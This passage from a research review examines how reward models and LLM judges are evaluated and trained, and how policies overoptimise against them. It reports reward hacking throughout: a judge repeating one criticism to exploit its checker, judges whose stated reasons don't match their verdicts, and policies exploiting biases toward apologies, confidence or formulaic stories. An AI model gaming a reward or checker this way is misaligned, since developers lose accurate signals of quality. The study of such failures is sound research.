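Another experiment tested whether the critiques helped to improve answers. Each judge criticised answers selected by the same reward model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then revised them, under instructions to change only what the critique called for. On HumanEval+, a programming test, the revised answers scored 87.2% with critiques from the new judge and 82.3% with critiques from the verdict-only judge. On mathematics, the scores were 68.4% and 67.0%. Improved answers are better evidence that critiques are accurate than resemblance to human critiques is,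 because a false criticism would be unlikely to fix a program.

### Do better reasons bring better generalisation?

Rewarding a judge for its reasons as well as its verdicts seems to help mainly on unfamiliar pairs. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained judges on HelpSteer3 pairs, some with rewards for verdicts alone and others with rewards that also depended on their reasons. During training, both groups earned almost the same reward for correct verdicts. But on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which draw on other sources, the judges whose reasons counted scored 2 to 9 points higher.

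The reasons generalised much less well. On creative-writing pairs with different annotators, rationale consistency was 23.9% before training, 16.8% after training on verdicts alone and 25.3% after training on both verdicts and rationales. The combined reward prevented a decline but raised consistency by only 1.4 points, compared with 12.1 on HelpSteer3.

Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge with and without the reward for critiques, keeping everything else the same, and compared the two versions on familiar and unfamiliar sources.

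| Test | Verdict reward only | With critique reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 (in the training data) | 71.25 | 73.81 | 2.56 |
| LitBench (in the training data) | 65.40 | 65.83 | 0.43 |
| RewardBench 2 | 54.40 | 57.57 | 3.17 |
| HREF (instruction following) | 66.50 | 69.26 | 2.76 |
| WPB (writing) | 53.25 | 55.21 | 1.96 |
| SCAN-HPD (general) | 67.09 | 68.22 | 1.13 |
| WQ-LMArena (writing) | 53.14 | 54.16 | 1.02 |

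Rewarding critiques raised scores by an average of 1.5 points on the two familiar sources and 2.0 on the other five. It helped on every source, with no clear extra benefit on unfamiliar data. The overall gain is 1.9 points. The paper's averages imply 3.2, but it gives the average with the critique reward as 64.8, when its seven scores average 63.4.

A judge's reasons can also improve while its accuracy barely changes. Lai and colleagues trained judges by rewarding them only when both the verdict and the reasons passed. Compared with rewarding the verdict alone, this cut spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 from 44.6% to 34.6% for an 8-billion-parameter judge. Its accuracy rose by 0.2 points on HelpSteer3 and 0.6 on RewardBench 2, and fell by 0.1 on PPE-Preference, a set of human choices from another source. For a 14-billion-parameter judge, spurious correctness fell from 46.9% to 29.2%, while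 accuracy rose by 0.8 points on HelpSteer3 and 3.9 on RewardBench 2 and did not change on PPE-Preference.

Where accuracy did improve, sounder judgement may not be the only cause. A reward for reasons, like partial credit for the strength of a preference, lets the judge keep learning through GRPO from pairs where every sampled verdict is right. Comparing the two rewards in an experiment would show how much the reasons themselves contribute. The judge can also learn from the human comments what experts consider a fault, for example in a piece of code, which a bare label doesn't show.

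### The checker is also a model

Each of these methods needs a language model to decide whether a reason is good. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested possible checkers on 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with their labels 92% of the time when it was given the human critique for comparison, and GPT-5 mini, the cheaper model they used in training, agreed 86% of the time. Without the human critique, agreement fell to 73% and 49% respectively. The models were therefore much better at checking whether a critique matched a human's than at judging it on their own, although 49 cases leave a wide margin of error.

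Checking errors also affect the measured rates of flawed critiques. If Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flags 8% of sound critiques and misses 8% of flawed ones, the 26% rate measured for its own critiques corresponds to a true rate of about 21%.

In *R-Align*, Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and checked other models' reasons against them. For RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, it wrote the references to fit a correct label it had already seen. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of spurious correctness on all three benchmarks, at 5.6%, 1.7% and 1.6%. It may well be a good judge, but any model would have an advantage if its reasons were compared with references it had written itself.

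Wang, Liu and colleagues found that two different checkers gave almost identical scores (R² = 0.98). This agreement rules out a quirk of one checker, but both could still share the same error.

A judge can also learn to exploit the checker. When Wang, Wang and colleagues rewarded recall alone, the judge wrote more and more criticisms to match the human ones. When they rewarded F1 instead, it eventually learned to repeat the same criticism, and they had to tell the checker to look for repetition.

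Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, also note that a sound argument may differ from the reference reasons, while a poor one may resemble them. Their method instead checks whether a judge's claims are supported by the answers, cover the important differences and justify the verdict. Compared with training on verdicts from the same source, it raised accuracy by 2.7 to 3.7 points on RM-Bench and JudgeBench for two 8-billion-parameter judges. But language models carry out these checks too. About 3,000 of the 8,000 training comparisons came from prompts where every sampled verdict was right, so this method, too, may do better partly because it has more to learn from.

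### A stated reason may not be the cause

A judge may give a sound reason that had no influence on its verdict. The critiques that Wang, Wang and colleagues reward are short summaries at the end of a longer reasoning trace, and the verdict may already be fixed before the judge writes them. A verdict can even contradict the stated reasons, as it did with the judges that learned to list good reasons and then go against them. According to *C2-Faith* (2026), it remains unclear whether language models can distinguish reasoning that supports an answer from reasoning that only sounds plausible.

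*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tests whether model judges are influenced by labels that identify a text's source, which shouldn't affect their verdicts. The judges compare two summaries, one from a large language model and one from an older extraction program. The researchers hide the labels, show them correctly, swap them or replace them with meaningless badges, while the summaries stay the same. Verdicts and explanations both shifted towards the labels. The researchers also measure changes in the explanation when the verdict stays the same, which would show that a judge was fitting its account of the texts to a label. Making the judge record evidence from the texts before scoring them reduced the effect.

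A judge that writes its criteria before reading the answers can't tailor them to an answer it already prefers. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) use this order in *CE-RM*. With Qwen3-Max as the judge, RM-Bench accuracy was 79.8% when it scored each answer directly and 83.0% when it first wrote criteria from the prompt alone. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter judge by RL on about 5,700 pairs with ordinary preference labels, rewarding criteria that led to higher scores for the chosen answer. A developer can therefore train the criteria without human explanations, though the judge may still apply good criteria badly.

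Wang, Liu and colleagues call correct verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the term usually means that a model pursues goals of its own and behaves well in training so that its developers won't change them. Their results can be explained without such goals or any intention to mislead. Rationale consistency measures the overlap between two lists of reasons, and a judge can score badly because it didn't count the characters, learned a shortcut or wrote vaguely. The score could decline during training because checking evidence takes effort and the verdict reward gives no credit for it. Evidence of deception would have to show that the judge had the real reason available and gave a different one to influence its training.

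## Does test accuracy predict what happens when a policy is trained against the reward model?

Test accuracy is measured on a fixed set of answers, but a policy generates new ones as it trains, and it shifts towards answers that the reward model overrates as well as towards good ones. An error too rare to affect test accuracy can therefore become the main influence on what the policy learns.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the reward model score it above every other answer, even if the answer is bad. In a test of 3,000 pairs, about six would contain the phrase, so the error could lower accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points. Best-of-16 would select an answer with the phrase on 1.6% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 on 63%. In RL, every such answer gets a high reward, so the policy could soon write the phrase every time. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond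 Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model with this kind of error, which gave high scores to answers containing apologies.

Reward overoptimisation occurs when further optimisation raises the reward model's score but lowers the real quality of the answers. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

### Measuring overoptimisation with a gold reward model

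Tracking real quality throughout a training run would take a very large number of human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held out a tenth of the pairs, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common RL algorithm), and scored the answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

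As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. To describe the curves, the researchers measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), where π₀ is the starting policy. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score follows

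best-of-N: d(α − βd)

RL: d(α − β ln d)

α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for N = 16, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = α/(2β) = 2.5, or N is about 1,400, and falls to 1.16 by N = 60,000. If β were 0.1, the score would still be rising at N = 60,000. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

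Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the gold score rises on average by a fixed share of any gain in the proxy's score. That share is three quarters when the noise has a third of the gold score's variance. The gold score therefore rises more slowly than the proxy's but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers moving outside the proxy's training distribution, as when a policy keeps lengthening its answers after extra length has stopped helping. On this reading, β measures how badly a reward model fails out of distribution. β decreased smoothly as the proxies got larger.

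In the same paper, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on four times as much data improved the gold score, but making four passes through the same data did not. Penalising KL divergence made the gold score level off earlier but did not change the score at any given divergence, so it worked like stopping early. The formula implies that if a team retrains the reward model on fresh labels k times during a run, with each stage covering an equal distance, the final gold score rises by βd ln k (1.39βd for four stages), provided that α and β stay the same.

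This experiment is a best case in one respect, because the gold model's labels were perfectly consistent and recorded exactly the policy's real objective. Human raters are inconsistent and can prefer answers that only look good. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits policies trained with DPO and similar methods, when GPT-4's judgements are used in place of the gold score. A theoretical follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), treats the distance the policy moves and the amount of preference data as separate budgets, and criticises earlier work for often taking the proxy as given.

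Gao and colleagues also compared proxies' losses on held-out pairs with the gold scores of the answers each proxy chose from 1,000 candidates. They found weak evidence that proxies with equal losses are equally robust to optimisation. However, all the proxies had learned from the same gold model and differed only in size and amount of data.

### How well accuracy predicts regret

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested the prediction more directly. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same pairs, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. Every reward model then served in turn as the gold model for the other nine. To measure how much a policy lost by training on a proxy, they calculated

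(gold score after training on the proxy − starting gold score) / (gold score after training on the gold model − starting gold score)

If the policy scores 1 before training, 5 after training on the gold model and 3 after training on the proxy, the result is 0.5, which means training on the proxy achieved half the possible gain.

Accuracy on RewardBench's pairs correlated with this measure at 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.64 under PPO without a penalty on drift. Policies trained on reward models with similar accuracy could still differ widely. These correlations may overstate how well accuracy predicts the result of training, because flipping labels at random adds unsystematic errors to a reward model. Real reward models also differ in which features they over-reward, and a policy can exploit a consistent bias towards length much more easily than scattered mistakes.

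### RewardBench 2 under best-of-N and PPO

Malik and colleagues ran the largest comparison using ordinary reward models. In their best-of-N experiment, the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, code, factual knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each prompt. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they selected. The benchmark's factual domain was the best single predictor, and its mathematics domain predicted results on mathematics and code particularly well.

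The high correlation makes sense because the two tasks are similar. The reward model picks the best of four answers in RewardBench 2 and the best of sixteen in this test, and the policy hasn't adapted to the reward model in either case. The 113 reward models also ranged from weak to strong, which makes any correlation larger than it would be among the few a developer might consider.

A good average can also hide failures. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) plots the quality of reward models' choices as the number of candidates grows from 1 to 32. On MBPP-Plus, a set of programming problems with tests for checking solutions, many reward models overoptimised within that range, eventually picking worse programs as the number of candidates grew.

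With PPO, the RewardBench 2 score was much less informative. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model against each of 17 reward models and averaged each resulting policy's scores on nine tests. The model averaged 54.1 before PPO, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Low-scoring reward models tended to produce weaker policies, but all those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced about equally good ones, with averages close to the DPO version's. The researchers reported each run's best intermediate checkpoint, which hides any decline later in training, so they could have missed differences in resistance to overoptimisation.

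That result holds only for reward models that shared their origins with the policy. When the reward model started from Llama-3.1-Instruct instead of a Tulu model, or had learned only from prompts unlike those in PPO training, the policy did much worse. Some of the top reward models on the benchmark failed to improve the policy at all. Changing the penalty on the policy's drift did not close the gap. Other benchmarks also predicted best-of-N results well and PPO results poorly. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to a model related to their policy, instead of downloading the reward model. They don't establish why shared origins matter so much, but a related reward model may have seen more text like the policy's.

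### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues used human votes to rate policies trained using nine popular reward models that scored well on the original RewardBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model's scores determined the chosen and rejected answers for DPO. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies. The ratings use an Elo-style scale, on which a 38-point lead means winning about 55% of comparisons. The table also gives each reward model's accuracy in telling correct from incorrect answers on five tests with checkable results.

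| Reward model used in training | Accuracy on checkable answers (%) | Policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61 | 1189 |
| None (original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56 | 1173 |
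| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61 | 1172 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so training with the last four reward models had no detectable benefit. One of the four is Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which led the RewardBench leaderboard that autumn. Across all nine, higher RewardBench scores were associated with lower-rated policies. The researchers had picked reward models that were already near the top, and score differences within such a narrow range may be a poor measure of quality. Fitting to the benchmark could also help explain the result. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) warns that optimising a reward model for one benchmark can lower its scores on others and may harm the policies trained with it.

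The researchers had also collected 16,038 earlier votes from the same website. A reward model's accuracy on these votes was the best single predictor of its policy's rating, ahead of its accuracy on checkable answers. They reported an overall correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the ratings. How well a reward model ranked 20 chatbots overall hardly predicted its policy's rating, even though the ranking came from the same votes.

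The correlation of 0.77 is based on nine reward models, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and it was the highest among the many measures the researchers tried. The test also closely resembled the outcome, since Chatbot Arena users supplied the earlier votes, most of the training prompts and the final ratings. It is sensible to choose a test whose raters and prompts match the eventual users, but a developer with different users shouldn't expect the same correlation. When the researchers adjusted the final ratings for answer style, accuracy on the votes predicted them slightly less well, while accuracy on checkable answers predicted them as well as before.

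This experiment can't show much about overoptimisation either. The original Llama generated all the answers before DPO began, so no reward model scored answers from a policy that was adapting to it.

### Reasoning judges as trainers

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies against reward models and found that a clear advantage on the test set became a disadvantage in training. They studied creative writing, using LitBench's pairs of Reddit stories. Their gold judge was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs to pick the story with more votes without giving any reasoning. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used it to relabel almost 22,000 other pairs, then trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, on those labels.

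At each size, they trained one judge by SFT to output only its verdict and another by GRPO to reason first. The reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge more often on held-out pairs at every size. The reasoning judges' scores depended heavily on the training method. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters scored 60.0% before training, 60.7% after STaR, 64.7% after imitating traces from a 32-billion-parameter model (distillation) and 83.2% after GRPO.

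The researchers then used the judges to train policies by online DPO. At each step, the current policy wrote two stories for every prompt, a judge compared them in both orders, and DPO trained the policy to favour the preferred story. If the two verdicts cancelled out, the researchers dropped the pair. The gold judge periodically compared the policies' stories, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings. The table gives the highest rating reached by a policy trained with an answer-only judge minus the highest reached by one trained with a reasoning judge.

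| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judges won seven of the eight matched settings. Their average lead across all eight was 126 rating points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Averaging each run's five best ratings gives the same seven wins. The interval for the lead is entirely above zero in five settings, but these intervals cover only uncertainty in the recorded comparisons. Each setting had one training run per judge, and a second run might have come out differently.

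Policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more, losing an average of 130 points between their peak and last ratings, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, the reasoning judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The two scales aren't comparable, but a rising judge rating and a falling gold rating are the pattern expected from overoptimisation. Individual ratings were noisy, and the gold rating had been 577 ten steps before the end.

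Policy size also affected when the gold rating peaked. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion one around step 320, and the two smallest near the end of training. Gao and colleagues had found that a larger policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one, so its size hadn't made it exploit the proxy sooner. The two studies used different training methods and located the peak differently, one by training steps and the other by how far the policy had moved from its starting point.

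Accuracy was also an unreliable guide to when to stop training a judge. The researchers trained policies with checkpoints of one reasoning judge, saved every 50 GRPO steps. The judge's held-out accuracy rose steadily from 59.7% to 82.3%, but the checkpoint at 79.2% trained a better policy than the final one. Accuracy still separated poor judges from useful ones in the main experiment, where judges trained by GRPO led to higher gold ratings than untrained ones.

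One reason is that accuracy measures how many errors a judge makes, not how those errors affect training. In DPO, let Δ be how much more training has raised the log-probability of the better story than that of the worse one. Reversing the label on a pair changes the gradient by β∇Δ, where β is DPO's constant and ∇Δ is the direction that favours the better story. Suppose two judges each mislabel 20% of pairs. If one judge's errors are scattered, many of these changes will cancel, but if the other always errs in favour of melodramatic endings, the changes will add up and the policy will learn to write melodrama. Each judge's policy also trains on a different set of pairs, because pairs with conflicting verdicts are dropped. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation and did not measure the gradients.

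### What the reversal leaves open

The answer-only judges were trained with SFT and the reasoning judges with GRPO, so the difference in results could come from the reasoning or from the training objective. Testing an answer-only judge trained with GRPO would show which one was responsible.

The choice of gold judge could also have produced the reversal, because it was an answer-only Qwen3 model trained by SFT, like the winning judges. On stories unlike its training data, it might revert to the preferences of the original Qwen3 model, and the smaller answer-only judges might revert to similar ones. Their policies would then earn high gold ratings because the gold judge shared those preferences. The researchers raise this possibility and suggest comparing the gold judge with the original model, both on human-written stories and on stories the policies wrote late in training.

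They also had a second judge, Qwen3-235B, compare the best-rated stories from two of the settings, but didn't ask people to read the stories. It preferred those produced after training with the answer-only judge in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with an interval from 42% to 63%). This doesn't clearly support a general advantage, but it doesn't refute one, because 80 comparisons could easily miss a moderate difference and the second judge was another answer-only Qwen model.

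Some evidence suggests that the gold judge was rewarding formulaic stories. When the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only checkpoint opened with the same line. A reader might like any one of these stories and notice the repetition only after seeing several. Comparisons of single stories can't detect this loss of variety, so a policy can gain gold rating while becoming much less useful to a writer.

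The reversal is still good evidence against choosing a judge by held-out accuracy alone, because the same gold judge supplied the labels for both measurements. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more on human stories, but it usually gave lower ratings to the policies trained against them. The experiment can't show whether reasoning judges generally train worse policies, particularly in mathematics or code, where reasoning has improved accuracy most.

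### A length correction that failed under selection

Test scores can mislead about fixes to a reward model as well as about the reward model itself. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates how reward varies with length across a large collection of answers and subtracts that trend. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) applied this correction to five reward models. It worked by one test, since the average absolute correlation between reward and length on pooled answers to AlpacaEval's prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

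Best-of-N, however, compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, all four of the newer reward models preferred shorter answers after this calibration, and three had a stronger length preference than before. On grade-school mathematics, the calibration strengthened the same four models' preference for longer answers. Fein and colleagues report an average within-prompt correlation between reward and length, ignoring sign, of 0.116 after the calibration and 0.035 after their own correction.

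For example, suppose a simple question has answers of 100 and 200 words that both score 1, and a complex question has answers of 500 and 600 words that both score 5. Length makes no difference within either question, but across all four answers, reward rises by about 0.94 per 100 words because the complex question has longer answers and higher scores. Subtracting that trend removes the correlation across the four answers, but the longer answer to each question then scores 0.94 points lower than the shorter one, so best-of-N would always choose the shorter one. Bradley-Terry training makes such cases likely because it doesn't determine the overall level of scores for each prompt.

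The correction had mixed effects on the chosen answers. Under best-of-N on AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate fell below its original level for two reward models and rose for two others. On mathematics, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one reward model. The pooled correlation could not show when the correction helped. Lamparth and Fein also proposed the rival method, though they report that their own correction lowered quality for one of the five reward models too.

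### When a penalty on length affects confidence

Lamparth and colleagues also trained a policy with a length penalty. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct learned by GRPO from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with the reward

reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

At λ = 8, the length penalty takes 16 points off a 200-token answer. Increasing λ from 0 to 8 shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with open answers, fell from 56% to 41%, while the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. The team repeated each setting with four random seeds, and policies trained without the penalty kept their original accuracy and confidence, so the penalty caused the TriviaQA drop and the higher confidence.

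Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution: suppressing one shortcut leads the policy to exploit another. The explanation is plausible because hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and this reward model already strongly rewarded confident answers, even wrong ones. But brevity could also lower accuracy directly, if a 3-billion-parameter model recalls facts better when it writes out related details first. Repeating the run with the reward corrected for both length and hedging would help to separate the two causes.

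*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* had similarly found that adding a length correction to DPO changed the trade-off between drift and win rate but did not reduce overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores computed only on a fixed test distribution cannot determine what happens when a policy is trained against the reward model. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting policy. The test distribution, the true quality, and the rewards before and after a bias correction are the same, so every test score is identical. Yet the correction succeeds in the first case, succeeds but increases another bias in the second, shifts the policy to another bias without improving quality in the third, and overcorrects in the fourth. This fits Malik and colleagues' finding that the same reward model can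 suit one policy and fail with another. The proof does not show how common such cases are. Lamparth and colleagues also examined 30 published works on reducing bias and found none that reported enough about the trained policy to rule out the bad outcomes.

### Which measurements predict policy outcomes?

The table lists the main results by setting. The correlations come from different experiments, so they show a pattern but aren't enough to rank the measurements precisely.

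| How the reward model was used | Measurement | Relation to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16, 113 reward models (Malik et al.) | RewardBench 2 score | Correlation of 0.87 |
| Best-of-N, ten reward models with flipped labels (Wen et al.) | RewardBench accuracy | Correlation of 0.75 |
| PPO, the same ten | RewardBench accuracy | Correlation of 0.64 |
| PPO, 17 reward models (Malik et al.) | RewardBench 2 score | Rules out weak ones; little use above about 50, or with a policy of different origins |
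| Offline DPO, nine reward models (Frick et al.) | Accuracy on votes from the same website | Best single predictor |
| Offline DPO, the same nine | RewardBench score | Negative correlation |
| Online DPO, eight matched settings (Raychev et al.) | Agreement with the gold judge on human stories | More accurate type of judge did worse in seven |

Test accuracy predicts results best when a reward model selects among answers from a fixed policy. Under RL, it is better for ruling out bad reward models than for choosing between good ones. The DPO experiment with nine reward models also shows that the test's raters and prompts can matter even when the policy cannot exploit the reward model.

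How researchers build the test also affects how well it predicts the outcome, and the best design depends on the optimisation method. Wen and colleagues sorted answers by gold score and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy best predicted the results of best-of-N when the chosen answers came from the middle of the ranking and the rejected ones from lower down. It best predicted the results of PPO when the chosen answers came from near the top and the rejected ones from the middle. PPO pushes the policy towards the top of the ranking, so a reward model needs to be reliable there. Taking all the test answers from the policy's own starting model did not consistently help. Using more answers per prompt did, even with the same total number of labels.

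Testing a reward model on the subject of interest helped predict best-of-N results but was unreliable for PPO. Accuracy on mathematics pairs correlated at 0.61 with the best-of-N result on mathematics prompts, but only at 0.15 with the PPO result. One possible reason is that PPO trains a single policy on all the prompts, so what it learns from one subject can change its answers on another. For a similar reason, a reward model's worst category may matter more than its average. In Frick and colleagues' data, accuracy on the votes best predicted policy ratings when they summarised each reward model by its weaker categories, with a correlation of up to 0.80. With only nine reward models, that small improvement could be due to chance, but it would be expected if policies exploit weak spots.

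The most direct test of a reward model is to optimise against it briefly and measure the result. Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-N or a short RL run with at least two starting policies of different origins, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. Best-of-N takes less compute but moves less far from the starting policy, since even 60,000 candidates per prompt correspond to a KL divergence of only 10. A short RL run can also miss a late decline. In Raychev and colleagues' run with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the gold rating was still at its peak at step 320, so a run stopped there would not have shown the later fall. The developer also needs to score the outputs with something the policy wasn't trained against, such as human raters, or unit tests where the task allows them.
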